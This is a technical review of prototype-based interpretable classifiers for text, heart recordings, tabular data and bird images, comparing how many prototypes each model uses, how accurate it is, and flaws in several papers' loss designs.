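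Hong and colleagues started with 200 prototypes and found that the model hardly used most of them. On Amazon reviews, 92 were not active for any sentence in the validation data, while one was active for more than 40% of the sentences. They removed prototypes that were rarely active and retrained the later layers. With a cut-off of 0.5%, only 14 remained, and accuracy was still 91.8%.

These are the results for all six collections. DistilBERT is a language model without prototypes, and the last column gives the smallest number of prototypes that kept the accuracy of the version with an adjustable encoder:

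| Reviews | DistilBERT | ProtoryNet, adjustable encoder | ProtoryNet, frozen encoder | ProSeNet | Prototypes after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 8 |
| Amazon | 94.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 14 |
| Yelp | 96.7% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 15 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 90.3% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 86.9% | 23 |
| Hotels | 97.6% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 7 |
| Steam | 95.5% | 92.4% | 87.6% | 83.4% | 17 |

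ProtoryNet's 15 Yelp prototypes contain about 200 words altogether and fit on half a page, while those in ProSeNet's restaurant model contain about 1,200. Almost all of the difference comes from ProtoryNet having fewer prototypes, since its prototypes average 13 words and ProSeNet's shortened ones average 15.

Hong and colleagues claim that ProSeNet needs hundreds of prototypes to perform reliably, but this is an exaggeration for reviews, where its accuracy levelled off at about 40 prototypes and the final model kept about 80. Only ProSeNet's protein model, with 200 prototypes, comes close to what they describe. A fairer comparison for restaurant reviews is 40 prototypes for ProSeNet against 15 for Hong and colleagues' model. Even this is rough, because ProSeNet's figure comes from short reviews, and longer ones might well need more.

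A short list also makes matches looser, because if 15 sentences have to represent everything people write about restaurants, many inputs will get a prototype with a different meaning. In one positive review, the customer calls a restaurant pricey but worth it. The active prototype, which has a sentiment score of 0.03, is a complaint that for that kind of money the writer would rather go somewhere with good service. The model still classified the review correctly, but that line of the explanation would mislead a restaurant owner.

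### Does comparing sentences improve accuracy?

Over the six collections, ProtoryNet averaged 92.7% accuracy with an adjustable encoder and 88.3% with a frozen one, while ProSeNet averaged 88.4%. ProtoryNet's average advantage over ProSeNet therefore depends entirely on adjusting the encoder, which has more than 256 million parameters. On Rotten Tomatoes, the frozen version was almost ten points less accurate than ProSeNet and also less accurate than a simple model based only on which words occur. These results contradict Hong and colleagues' claim that both versions beat the interpretable alternatives.

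Splitting the reviews by length gives better evidence about the choice of unit. On Yelp reviews of fewer than 25 words, ProSeNet was 94.3% accurate and the frozen ProtoryNet was 86.3% accurate. On longer Yelp reviews, ProtoryNet was more accurate, at 94.9% compared with 93.1% for ProSeNet. Amazon reviews showed the same reversal, and ProtoryNet was also more accurate on long reviews of hotels, games and IMDB films. On Rotten Tomatoes, however, ProSeNet was more accurate at both lengths, although two thirds of those reviews are short.

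A plausible reason is that a short review often consists of one sentence, so ProtoryNet has to classify it using a single prototype, while ProSeNet can combine evidence from several. For a ten-sentence review, ProtoryNet makes ten matches, so one bad match matters less.

### Selecting fragments of the input

ProSeNet and ProtoryNet both measure similarity in the latent space, which the reader can't see. Zhang, Gao and Ma (2023), in *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling*, say this leaves a gap between the explanation and the original input. Their model, SESM, selects fragments of the input itself. It has several *heads*, one for each concept, and each head selects the part of the input that most activates its concept. The prediction is a linear combination of the concepts. To find out what a concept means, the reader compares the selected fragment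 with fragments that the same head selected from other inputs.

Zhang and colleagues add training objectives for diversity, stability and locality. The diversity objective is meant to make the heads select different things. Stability matters because the comparison across inputs is useless if a head picks praise for the food from one review and a remark about parking from the next.

Without locality, one head can select the entire input while the others select nothing. Penalising overlap between heads doesn't prevent this, because an empty selection overlaps with nothing. With two heads and a review of six words, the overlap is zero whether each head selects a different three words or one head selects all six. In the second case, the "fragment" is the whole review, so it is useless as an explanation. Any penalty that grows faster than the length of a selection would distinguish the two cases.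 If the penalty is the squared length, the total is 9 + 9 = 18 for the even split and 36 for the lopsided one.

Zhang and colleagues report competitive accuracy in several domains. ProtoryNet avoids the problem of the greedy head more crudely, by splitting text into units at punctuation marks.

### Phrases within a sentence

A sentence such as "the visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable" contains two opinions, and a single sentence prototype has to mix them together. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) instead finds a separate phrase in the input for each prototype. It first cuts the text into short runs of words and measures how similar each run is to the prototype. It then fits a set of bell curves to the similarities along the text. The centre of the curve with the largest weight becomes the centre of the phrase, and the width of that curve determines the phrase's length.

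The model encodes each phrase again, compares it with its prototype and feeds the similarities into a logistic regression. Readers can therefore calculate each prototype's contribution by multiplying its similarity by its weight, which they could not do with ProtoryNet's LSTM. In one positive film review, the three most influential prototypes concerned entertainment, humour and acting, with similarities of 0.708, 0.549 and 0.730 and weights of 0.985, 0.247 and 0.931. Their contributions add up to about 1.51, of which humour accounts for 0.14.

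To encourage diversity, Wei and Zhu reward the sum of 1 − cos(*pᵢ*, *pⱼ*) over all pairs of prototypes. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The flaw in this formula is that two pairs of duplicates can score higher than four distinct prototypes. If each pair is counted in both orders, four mutually perpendicular prototypes score 12, while two identical prototypes pointing one way and two identical ones pointing the opposite way score 16, the maximum for four prototypes. In sentiment classification, those duplicates could be the same praise twice and the same complaint twice.

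Other parts of the training presumably prevent this, such as repeatedly moving each prototype towards the average of the three most similar sentences from a pool of typical ones. The diversity reward does help in practice, since removing it lowered accuracy on all five collections tested, by between 1.1 points (Amazon) and 3.1 points (Yelp).

Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens beat every competitor on every data set, but their figures for ProtoryNet match those of its frozen version. ProtoryNet's stronger version is ahead of ProtoLens on IMDB (91.4% against 90.3%) and level with it on Yelp. Across the five review data sets that both papers used, ProtoLens leads the frozen version by an average of 3.4 points and the stronger version by 0.3. Changing ProtoLens's encoder made a bigger difference than 0.3 points. On IMDB, it reached 92.4% with bge-m3, another pretrained language encoder, and 89.7%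 with T5. I would not conclude from these numbers that phrases give better or worse accuracy than sentences.

### Heart recordings with several diagnoses

The same choice arises with signals. Ming and colleagues used single heartbeats as prototypes, each with one label, and two independent cardiologists confirmed that the prototypes were meaningful. But a single beat can't show that the intervals between beats are irregular, so prototypes for some disorders must be longer than one beat.

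A longer recording can also have several diagnoses at once, and a plain diversity penalty can then make patients with more diagnoses look less typical of each one. Suppose the penalty keeps the prototypes for diagnoses A and B a distance of 2 apart. A patient with only one of the diagnoses can have a similarity of 1 to its prototype. A patient with both should be close to both prototypes, but the best possible position is halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each, where ProSeNet's formula gives a similarity of exp(−1), or 0.37. With three diagnoses whose prototypes are all 2 apart, the best similarity to all three at once is 0.26.

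ProtoECGNet (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a prototype model for heart recordings with multiple labels, uses a contrastive loss, which pulls together pairs that belong together and pushes other pairs apart. Prototypes for diagnoses that often occur in the same patient can stay close, while those for unrelated diagnoses still have to separate. However, a doctor may find neighbouring prototypes harder to tell apart, and a model could learn to treat evidence for one diagnosis as evidence for another that often occurs with it.

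Labels of this kind require expert time. *ProtoSSL* (2026) studies self-supervised pretraining for prototype models, in which the encoder first learns from unlabelled data and is then transferred to a labelled task.

### The price of a shorter unit

Units that are too short can lower the model's accuracy as well as confuse the reader. Wei and Zhu built phrases from runs of one, three, five, seven and nine words, and runs of five gave the highest accuracy on all three collections they tested, probably because shorter runs lack context and longer ones begin to mix topics.

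Smaller units also seem to require more prototypes. ProtoLens did best with 40 prototypes on IMDB, 50 on Amazon, 50 on Yelp and 20 on hotels, compared with 8, 14, 15 and 7 for the pruned ProtoryNet. Wei and Zhu did not prune ProtoLens, which explains some of the difference. With ten prototypes, ProtoLens still reached 88.4% on IMDB.

A short prototype has the advantage of being easier to reuse in another domain. A remark about friendly staff means much the same in a restaurant as in a hotel, whereas it would be strange to compare a whole restaurant review with a hotel stay. When Wei and Zhu classified hotel reviews with prototypes from Yelp, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.4%.

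With ProtoryNet, the amount a reader has to read grows with the length of the input. A review of 20 sentences gives 20 matches, and at 13 words per prototype that is about 260 words to read in addition to the review, though many will be repeats. Three of ProSeNet's prototypes would take 45 words. ProtoLens can display three phrases however long the review is, but with 50 prototypes its decision is a sum of 50 contributions, and the reader doesn't see the other 47.

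## ProtoAttend: limiting the number of examples behind each decision

In *ProtoAttend*, Arık and Pfister (2019) tried to limit the number of examples that contribute to a decision, not only the number that a reader sees. Their classifier stores up to 32,768 whole training examples and, for each new input, gives them weights that add up to 1. Two inputs can therefore have entirely different prototypes, whereas ProSeNet has a fixed list. Training is designed to put most of each input's weight on a handful of examples.

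### Queries, keys and values

The weights come from *attention*, a mechanism that calculates how much each item in a collection should count for the input at hand. An encoder produces up to three vectors per example. The *query* of the new input and the *key* of a stored example serve only to measure how well the two match. The *value* contains the information that determines the label. A prediction takes four steps:

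1. The encoder computes the new input's query. It has already computed the keys and values of the store.
2. For each stored example, the model multiplies query and key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries (16 in these experiments). This is the example's score.
3. A normalising function turns the scores into weights *pⱼ* that are never negative and add up to 1.
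4. The model averages the stored values using these weights, and a linear function converts the average into a score for each class.

Because the last function is linear and the weights add up to 1, the model's output is the weighted average of the scores it would give each prototype separately. If one prototype has a weight of 0.6 and a "cat" score of 5, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a "cat" score of 2, a reader can check that the new picture's "cat" score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. But the network computes each prototype's scores, and they may not match the prototype's label in the data.

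### Why the input must also predict the label

Arık and Pfister found that prototypes can give accurate predictions and still be useless as explanations. They define a mixture of the input's own value *v* and the average of its prototypes' values,

(1 − α) × *v* + α × Σⱼ *pⱼvⱼ*,

and compute a prediction loss from it. With α at 0, only the input counts, as in an ordinary classifier, and with α at 1, only the prototypes count. These are some of the results on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes:

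| Loss used in training | Accuracy from the input's own value | Accuracy from the prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 94.28% | 13.13% |
| α = 1 | 10.92% | 94.21% |
| α = 0.5 | 94.01% | 94.25% |
| Sum of all three | 94.37% | 94.45% |

The model trained only with α at 1 classified 94% of the pictures correctly from their prototypes, but only about a tenth of the weight went to prototypes with the predicted label, as would be expected if the prototypes were picked at random. Arık and Pfister point out that such a model can use examples of some arbitrary other class. For example, it could learn to consistently represent boots by shirts, and its explanations would make no sense even if they used very few prototypes.

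Adding the loss with α at 0 prevents this. The linear function must then map a shirt's value to "shirt" when the shirt is the input, and the same value goes into the average when the shirt is a prototype. Arık and Pfister used the sum of all three losses from then on. Other mixtures were about as accurate, but the sum sometimes seemed, by eye, to give slightly better prototypes.

### From softmax to sparsemax

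The usual normalising function is *softmax*, the exponential formula that ProSeNet uses to convert its class totals into probabilities. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, and in a large store the small weights add up. An example whose score is 5 below the best gets only 0.7% of the best example's weight, but 10,000 such examples together get 67 times as much weight as the best one.

*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give weights of exactly zero. Of all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1, sparsemax returns the one closest to the list of scores in straight-line distance. It does this by subtracting the same threshold from every score and replacing negative results with zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights add up to 1.

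Take the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. If all three examples kept some weight, the threshold would have to be (1.9 − 1)/3 = 0.3, and the last weight would be negative. So that example drops out, and the threshold for the other two is (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4:

| Score | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 |

No weight can exceed 1, so the threshold is never more than 1 below the best score, and any example that scores at least 1 less than the best gets no weight. Any number of examples can lie within that margin. If 100 examples tie for the best score and the rest are far behind, each of the 100 gets a weight of 0.01. The encoder can also learn to spread the scores out. For instance, multiplying all three scores in the example by five would leave only the first with any weight.

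### The entropy penalty

To reduce the number of prototypes further, Arık and Pfister add a penalty on the *entropy* of the weights,

−Σⱼ *pⱼ* log *pⱼ*,

averaged over the inputs in a batch. The entropy is zero if one prototype has all the weight, and ln *n* if *n* prototypes share it equally. In the example it is 1.04 for softmax and 0.67 for sparsemax. ProSeNet's L1 penalty would have no effect here, because the sum of the weights is always 1. The entropy penalty also applies to each input's own weights, so it is a direct formula for per-decision sparsity, which ProSeNet's loss lacks.

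The penalty's factor was just 0.00008 for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. With that factor, going from 14 equally weighted prototypes to three would lower the loss by only about 0.0001. When Arık and Pfister made the factor large, training got stuck because the model had to rely on few prototypes before the encoder had learned which examples were relevant. Sparsemax gave better accuracy than softmax with a strong penalty.

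### How many examples a decision needs

For each test input, Arık and Pfister counted how many prototypes it takes for the weights to add up to 50%, 90% or 95%, and they report the median counts. The baseline in the table below is the same kind of encoder without prototypes. For Census Income, the model predicts from tabular personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Data | Version | Accuracy | Prototypes for 50% | For 90% | For 95% |
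|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 91.97% | – | – | – |
| | Softmax | 91.69% | 317 | 1,453 | 1,898 |
| | Sparsemax | 91.44% | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| | Sparsemax with penalty | 91.26% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Census Income | Baseline | 85.68% | – | – | – |
| | Softmax | 85.64% | 2,263 | 9,610 | 12,419 |
| | Sparsemax | 85.58% | 20 | 57 | 67 |
| | Sparsemax with penalty | 85.41% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

On CIFAR-10, reducing the number of prototypes from 1,453 to three lowered accuracy by 0.43 percentage points. The sparsest version makes 71 more mistakes per 10,000 pictures than the baseline, or about 9% more. Errors rose by a larger proportion on DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopedia texts in 14 classes. Sparsemax reduced the number of prototypes there from 190 to four but raised the error rate from 1.80% to 2.26%, a quarter more mistakes. On Fashion-MNIST, the version with the penalty needed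 two prototypes and was slightly more accurate than softmax (94.47% against 94.42%).

Decisions on Census Income are harder to explain with a few examples. With softmax, 90% of the weight was spread over 9,610 of the 15,360 people in the store. Even sparsemax needed 57 people, four times as many as for CIFAR-10. Arık and Pfister attribute such differences to how much the examples within a class resemble each other. People with high incomes can differ in ways such as age, education and occupation, so no small group of them closely matches a new case. The penalty still reduced the count to six, but lowered accuracy by a further 0.17 points.

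The contrast with softmax is partly due to the size of the store. Training used random stores of 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures, the most that fit into memory, while testing used 32,768. Softmax spreads weight over more examples as the store grows. Its 1,453 prototypes make up 4.4% of the large store, and the same share of a training store would be about 45. That is still far more than anyone would want to look at, but much closer to sparsemax's 14.

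Counting only the examples that make up 90% of the weight also understates how many softmax uses, since it gives every example in the store some weight. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) defines the local complexity of such a model as the number of examples it selects, so a softmax decision would have a complexity of 32,768. The medians also leave unknown how many prototypes the worst decisions need, so someone who must keep every explanation below, say, five examples can't rely on a median of three.

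### Agreement between prototypes as confidence

The prototypes have known labels, so the model can check how far they support its prediction. The confidence score is the total weight of the prototypes whose label matches the predicted one:

*C* = Σⱼ *pⱼ* × (1 if prototype *j* has the predicted label, otherwise 0).

If the prediction is "cat" and the prototypes are a cat with a weight of 0.6 and a dog with a weight of 0.4, the confidence is 0.6. A user can have the model abstain when the confidence is low and pass those cases to a person. On DBpedia, abstaining on 3% of the texts lowered the error from roughly 2% to 0.91%.

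For Fashion-MNIST, Arık and Pfister give an average confidence of 0.928 for correct predictions and 0.047 for wrong ones. The second number is implausible, because it would mean that a wrong label typically wins with less than 5% of the prototype weight. Arık and Pfister probably divided both confidence sums by the total number of test pictures. With an accuracy of 94.45%, the true averages would be about 0.98 and 0.85. Low confidence would still be a warning sign, but in a typical mistake, most of the weight would be on prototypes with the same wrong label.

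Sparsity makes the prototypes less useful for this purpose. With a single prototype, the confidence can only be 0 or 1. With two prototypes weighted 0.6 and 0.4, it can take four values, and with hundreds it varies almost continuously, so a user can set the abstention threshold much more finely. Arık and Pfister say that fewer prototypes leave less room for this trade-off and recommend softmax for it. They also used softmax in their main tests of abstention and of detecting inputs unlike the training data. The version with the most useful confidence score therefore uses more prototypes per decision than the version that explains a decision with three examples.

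An optional *confidence term* in the loss rewards the model for putting weight on prototypes that share the input's correct label. It sometimes improved the results, but it also favours explanations in which every example comes from one class. A doctor looking at a borderline case might learn more from a similar patient with the opposite diagnosis, and the term discourages the model from choosing such an example.

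Sparsity may help when the training labels are unreliable. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels deliberately made wrong, the sparse version was 60.5% accurate, compared with 57.0% for an ordinary network. The best weight for the entropy penalty was five times the best weight with 40% wrong labels. However, Arık and Pfister did not report results for the softmax version in this experiment, so the gain could come from using prototypes rather than from sparsity.

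### When few examples are too few

Arık and Pfister observed that pushing the model to rely on only one or two prototypes for most decisions can make the prototypes worse. The model then tends to match examples on features that separate the classes well but mean little to a person. For one photograph of a leopard, the model gave all the weight to a single prototype. It had the right label and a relevant coat pattern, but Arık and Pfister were not fully satisfied with it because it did not look especially similar to the photograph. Prototypes for skin lesions were also less convincing than those for other data, perhaps because the differences are hard to see and the encoder was less accurate.

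For the journal version, Arık and Pfister (2020) asked seven people to rate how much an extra picture helped explain the class predicted for an animal photograph. The top prototype scored 4.33 out of 5, a random picture from the predicted class 3.97 and a random picture from any class 1.33. Attention therefore picks better examples than chance, but most of the benefit came from showing an animal from the predicted class. The raters judged one extra picture at a time, so their scores don't indicate how many prototypes an explanation should have.

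### A large store and no reward for variety

Like the imaginary Model A, ProtoAttend explains single decisions briefly, but the model as a whole can't be described briefly. If each decision uses three prototypes, 10,000 decisions could together use almost the whole store. Arık and Pfister write that the store has to be large enough to contain reasonable prototypes for every input, so shrinking it would probably make some explanations worse. Training also takes longer (4.45 times as long on CIFAR-10) because the encoder has to process the candidates as well as the inputs at every step. Once the keys and values are stored, predictions need very little extra computation.

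The loss also doesn't reward diversity, and attention handles duplicates badly. Two copies of the same picture have the same key, so they always get the same weight. If three examples score 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, and the first two are copies, sparsemax gives them weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so two of the three examples in the explanation are identical. The entropy penalty can't remove just one copy, since no change to the encoder can separate their scores.

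Redundant examples are also a practical problem when explaining language models. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied explanations that rank training documents by their estimated influence on a trained model's output. They scored a selection of documents by how well the documents' gradients, the directions in which each would push the model's parameters, could together reproduce the gradient of the output. Common selection methods, such as showing the highest-ranked documents, often scored worse than random selection, because the highest-ranked documents tend to be outliers or to repeat one another.

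A selection method that also rewarded coverage made better use of a small number of documents. It measures coverage by how similar each candidate is to its closest selected document, much as SPOT does. One could filter ProtoAttend's prototypes in the same way before displaying them, but the display would then leave out examples that the decision used. To show varied prototypes without leaving any out, the model would have to be trained for variety.

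### Newer models that retrieve training examples

Several recent models for tables also look up training examples for each prediction, but they differ in how they use them. *Localized TabICLv2* (2026) describes a method that passes the nearest training rows to a second model, which beat a simple majority vote of those rows on 37 of 38 data sets. The rows therefore contain more information than a vote can extract, but a reader who sees them can't work out how the second model used them. *Memory Wrap* (2021), an earlier design for images, has a similar drawback because it selects a few examples with sparsemax and then feeds them, together with the input, into another network.

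Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, use a simpler last step than ProtoAttend. They start from TabICL, a pretrained network that takes a whole training table as context and classifies new rows without further training. Their version, KernelICL, replaces TabICL's final layer with a weighted average of the training labels. *RowNet* (2026) applies a similar idea to predicting numbers.

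Miftachov and colleagues measure sparsity by *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the entropy that ProtoAttend penalises. It can be read as an effective number of examples. In the example with three scores, it is about 2.8 for softmax and 2.0 for sparsemax. They divide it by the number of training rows to compare tables of different sizes. These are averages over 55 data sets with two classes each:

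| Final layer | Accuracy | Perplexity as a share of the training rows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.91% | – |
| Gaussian weights | 82.87% | 28.63% |
| Nearest neighbours, number tuned for accuracy | 82.79% | 11.89% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

Replacing the ordinary layer barely lowered accuracy as long as many examples could contribute. But if 11.89% of the training rows contribute, a table with 10,000 rows would give explanations of about 1,200 examples. Limiting the model to five examples lowered accuracy by 1.5 points compared with the tuned number, whereas ProtoAttend reduced the number to six on Census Income and lost 0.23 points compared with softmax.

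The data and networks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the gap may come from how the encoders were trained. ProtoAttend's encoder learns while sparsemax and the penalty restrict it to few examples. The five-neighbour version uses an encoder that Miftachov and colleagues trained with Gaussian weights, because the selection of neighbours isn't differentiable.

Work by Miftachov and colleagues also suggests that ProtoAttend might improve if its queries and keys came from the same layers. They currently come from separate layers, so a stored picture may not be the best match for itself, and a high score doesn't mean that two examples are close together in a common space. When Miftachov and colleagues used the same mapping for training and test rows, accuracy with Gaussian weights rose from 82.44% to 82.87%, and perplexity fell from 40.59% to 28.63% of the training rows.

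A common space also lets one check in what respect the retrieved examples are similar. On a diabetes data set, Miftachov and colleagues compared KernelICL's five neighbours with the five nearest patients in the raw data. KernelICL's neighbours matched the new patient more closely in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors, and less closely in skin thickness and insulin. Predictions from KernelICL's neighbours were also more accurate (75.3% compared with 68.8%).

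## Image classifiers built on prototypical parts: from ten per class to one per decision

ProtoAttend compares whole pictures, so a reader who sees two matched leopards still has to guess which features the network relied on. Models with *prototypical parts* instead compare regions, such as a bird's head or wing. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the basis for most later models of this kind. ProtoPNet stores ten parts for every class, or 2,000 for 200 bird species. Some of its successors store fewer parts, while others store as many but use fewer for each decision.

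### Ten parts for every species

The encoder turns a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 vectors, one for each patch of the picture. A prototype is a single vector of the same length. The model then scores each species in three steps:

1. It measures the distance *d* between a prototype and each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
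2. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype.
3. It multiplies these similarities by the species' weights and adds them up.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored woodpecker head, and the wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a stored wing. The reader sees each region next to the stored picture it matched.

Training first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes. Each prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. The loss is

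total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × cluster + λ₂ × separation.

The cluster term is the average, over all training images, of the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of its own class. One patch that matches one of the ten prototypes is therefore enough. The separation term is the negative of the same average, computed with the prototypes of other classes, so it rewards distance from them. For example, a yellow belly is a poor prototype for one warbler if other warblers have yellow bellies too.

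Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. Finally, training adjusts the weights, with an L1 penalty only on those that connect a prototype to classes other than its own. The penalty pushes those weights from −0.5 towards zero, so the model relies less on reasoning by elimination, which dominated Li and colleagues' earlier network.

Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class has a large enough lead. With *m* prototypes per class and weights of 1 and 0, the required lead is 2*m* log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where δ lies between 0 and 1 and limits how far the prototypes may move. The logarithm is always greater than log 2, so the required lead is at least 13.9 with ten prototypes per class but can be as low as 1.4 with one. The woodpecker's head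 and wing similarities add up to 10.9, less than the 13.9 needed with ten prototypes per class, so the theorem covers only fairly confident predictions.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six encoders on cropped bird photographs. Its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same encoder without prototypes. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy from between 78.0% and 80.2% for each alone to 84.8%, but each species then has 30 prototypes.

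The model may also have used more of the picture than the region it displays. Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProtoMask* that modern encoders are so deep that the vector for one patch can depend on the entire picture. ProtoMask therefore divides the picture with a segmentation model, crops it to each segment and encodes the crops separately. It was 73.0% accurate on birds with one segmentation model and 60.1% with another, compared with 68.6% for ProtoPNet in the same tests. Isolating parts therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy, but the result depends heavily on the segmentation.

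### Making the ten parts differ

No term in ProtoPNet's loss directly keeps prototypes of the same species apart from each other. In examples from Chen and colleagues, the three prototypes closest to a picture of a Florida jay all show wings, and the three closest to a picture of a cardinal all show heads.

*Orthogonality losses* address this by pushing the prototype vectors towards right angles. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, describe TesNet, a variant of ProtoPNet that encourages each class's prototypes to be orthogonal. If all vectors have length 1, a simple penalty of this kind is

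Σ (*pᵢ* · *pⱼ*)², summed over all pairs of prototypes in a class.

The inner product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Once squared, it adds 1 for a pair of duplicates, 0.25 for a pair at 60 degrees and nothing for a perpendicular pair. Opposite vectors also add 1, which removes the loophole in ProtoLens's diversity reward. A space with 128 dimensions can hold at most 128 mutually perpendicular vectors, so the ten prototypes of one species can all be perpendicular to each other, but the full set of 2,000 can't.

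Meinert and colleagues instead base their diversity loss on distances. For each class, the loss is exp(−α*S*), where *S* is the sum of the squared distances between the class's prototypes and α is a constant. This loss has a weakness similar to ProtoLens's. Suppose that α is 1, two of three prototypes are identical and the third is at a distance of 2 from both. Counting each pair in both orders, *S* is 16 and the loss is about 0.0000001, so it barely penalizes the duplicates.

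Neither formula guarantees that a reader will see different parts. One vector could encode the colour of a wing and a perpendicular vector could encode its stripes, and the explanation would then show two wings. It therefore makes sense to check locations too, as Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller do in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* by measuring how far apart the best matches of different prototypes lie in a picture. ProtoPNet's prototypes were poorly separated by this measure.

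### Sharing parts between species

In ProtoPNet, two species with the same yellow belly need two prototypes. *ProtoPShare* (2020) describes a way to merge such prototypes after training. Distance in the latent space is a bad guide to which ones to merge, because training pushes prototypes of different classes apart even when they look alike. ProtoPShare instead measures similarity by how the prototypes behave on the data. After merging, one prototype can have a strong weight for both the common yellowthroat and the prothonotary warbler.

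ProtoPool learns during training which classes should share a prototype. Each class has a fixed number of slots, and each slot starts as a set of probabilities over a common pool of prototypes. Random noise varies the prototypes each slot uses early on, and gradually decreases as training continues. By the end, nearly all of a slot's probability is on one prototype. With ten slots per class, 200 species would have 2,000 slots, so each prototype in a pool of 200 would be shared by ten species on average.

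ProtoPool also changes the similarity score from the highest value in the grid to the highest value minus the average. If a prototype scores 5 on one patch and 1 on the other 48, its new score is about 3.9. If it scores 5 on every patch, as a prototype showing sky might, its new score is 0.

ProtoPool's orthogonality loss penalizes assigning the same prototype to two slots of a class. But if the pool contains two nearly identical wing prototypes, each can be assigned to a different slot, and the slots will still be orthogonal.

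### A decision tree and a sparse scoring sheet

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a binary decision tree. At each branching point, the similarity between the picture and a prototype determines which way to go, and the end of the path gives the class. A path through nine prototypes makes a short explanation, but a full tree with paths of that length contains 511 prototypes. Because the tree is "soft", a similarity of 0.8 at a branching point sends 80% of the probability one way and 20% the other. The displayed path is the main route, but some probability also flows through the rest of the tree. A path can include parts that the picture lacks, so the explanation may again involve reasoning by elimination.

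PIP-Net treats each output channel of the encoder as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. It applies softmax across the channels at every patch, which encourages each patch to belong to only one prototype. One loss term rewards the model for assigning two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. Another makes sure that every prototype occurs at least once in a batch, so the model can't assign everything to a few. Since there are no vectors to project, people interpret a prototype by looking at the patches that activate it most.

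The weights in PIP-Net can't be negative. To keep the number of nonzero weights small, training replaces each class's output *z* with log(*z*² + 1). Raising the correct class's output from 10 to 20 increases this value by 1.4, while lowering a wrong class's output from 10 to 1 reduces it by 3.9. Removing weights that support wrong classes therefore helps training more than enlarging weights that are already large.

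### One prototype for each class score

Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, go further and let only one prototype count towards each class score. Their model still stores ten per class but ignores all except the one most similar to the picture:

score of class *k* = *wₖ* × (highest similarity among the ten prototypes of class *k*).

"One prototype per decision" means one prototype per class score. In one example, a photograph had a similarity of 4.99 to a Laysan albatross prototype, which gave that species a score of 15.89. The best western gull prototype had a similarity of 1.92 and gave a score of 5.11. The model chose the albatross. To understand why, a reader needs at least these two prototypes, and in principle all 200 class scores take part in the decision.

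A single vector from the grid contains little information about the rest of the bird, so Peng and colleagues compare whole maps instead. Each of their encoder's 64 channels produces a 7 × 7 map of where it responds, and a ProtoSolo prototype is one such map. The best-matching channel determines the similarity.

I think this weakens the explanation. A ProtoSolo prototype records a pattern of locations across the whole picture, so it hardly counts as a part. It also isn't tied to a particular channel, so if one channel responds to red feathers in the top left corner and another to stripes in the same place, both can match the same prototype. The formula alone therefore doesn't ensure that two matched pictures share a visible feature.

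### Five counts for one small task

Of the twelve properties of a good explanation in Nauta and Seifert's Co-12 list, *compactness* is the one that concerns size. Schlinge and colleagues measure it by global size, weight sparsity and local size. Local size is the number of prototypes whose similarity to the picture exceeds a tenth of the highest similarity for that picture. They also measure the ratio of negative to positive weights, because evidence for a class is easier to follow than evidence against other classes.

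Willard and colleagues add a *prototype sparsity* score,

(*K* + *K*/*G*) / (*P* + *P* × *A*/*G*),

where *K* is the number of classes, *P* the number of prototypes, *G* the number of patches in the grid and *A* the number of patches that each prototype spans. If every prototype spans one patch, this is just *K*/*P*, so ten prototypes per class score 0.1. Larger prototypes score somewhat lower. With six per class on a 7 × 7 grid, the score is 0.17 if each spans one patch and 0.14 if each spans nine. It is the only one of these measures that takes the length of a prototype into account. Willard and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, but it exceeds 1 when a model has fewer prototypes than classes, as ProtoPool can.

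An imaginary classifier for four bird species could be built in three ways. The *exclusive* version has three prototypes per species, twelve in all. The *shared* version has a pool of six prototypes, and each species uses three of them. The *best-match* version has the same twelve prototypes as the exclusive one but counts only the best-matching prototype of each species, as ProtoSolo does.

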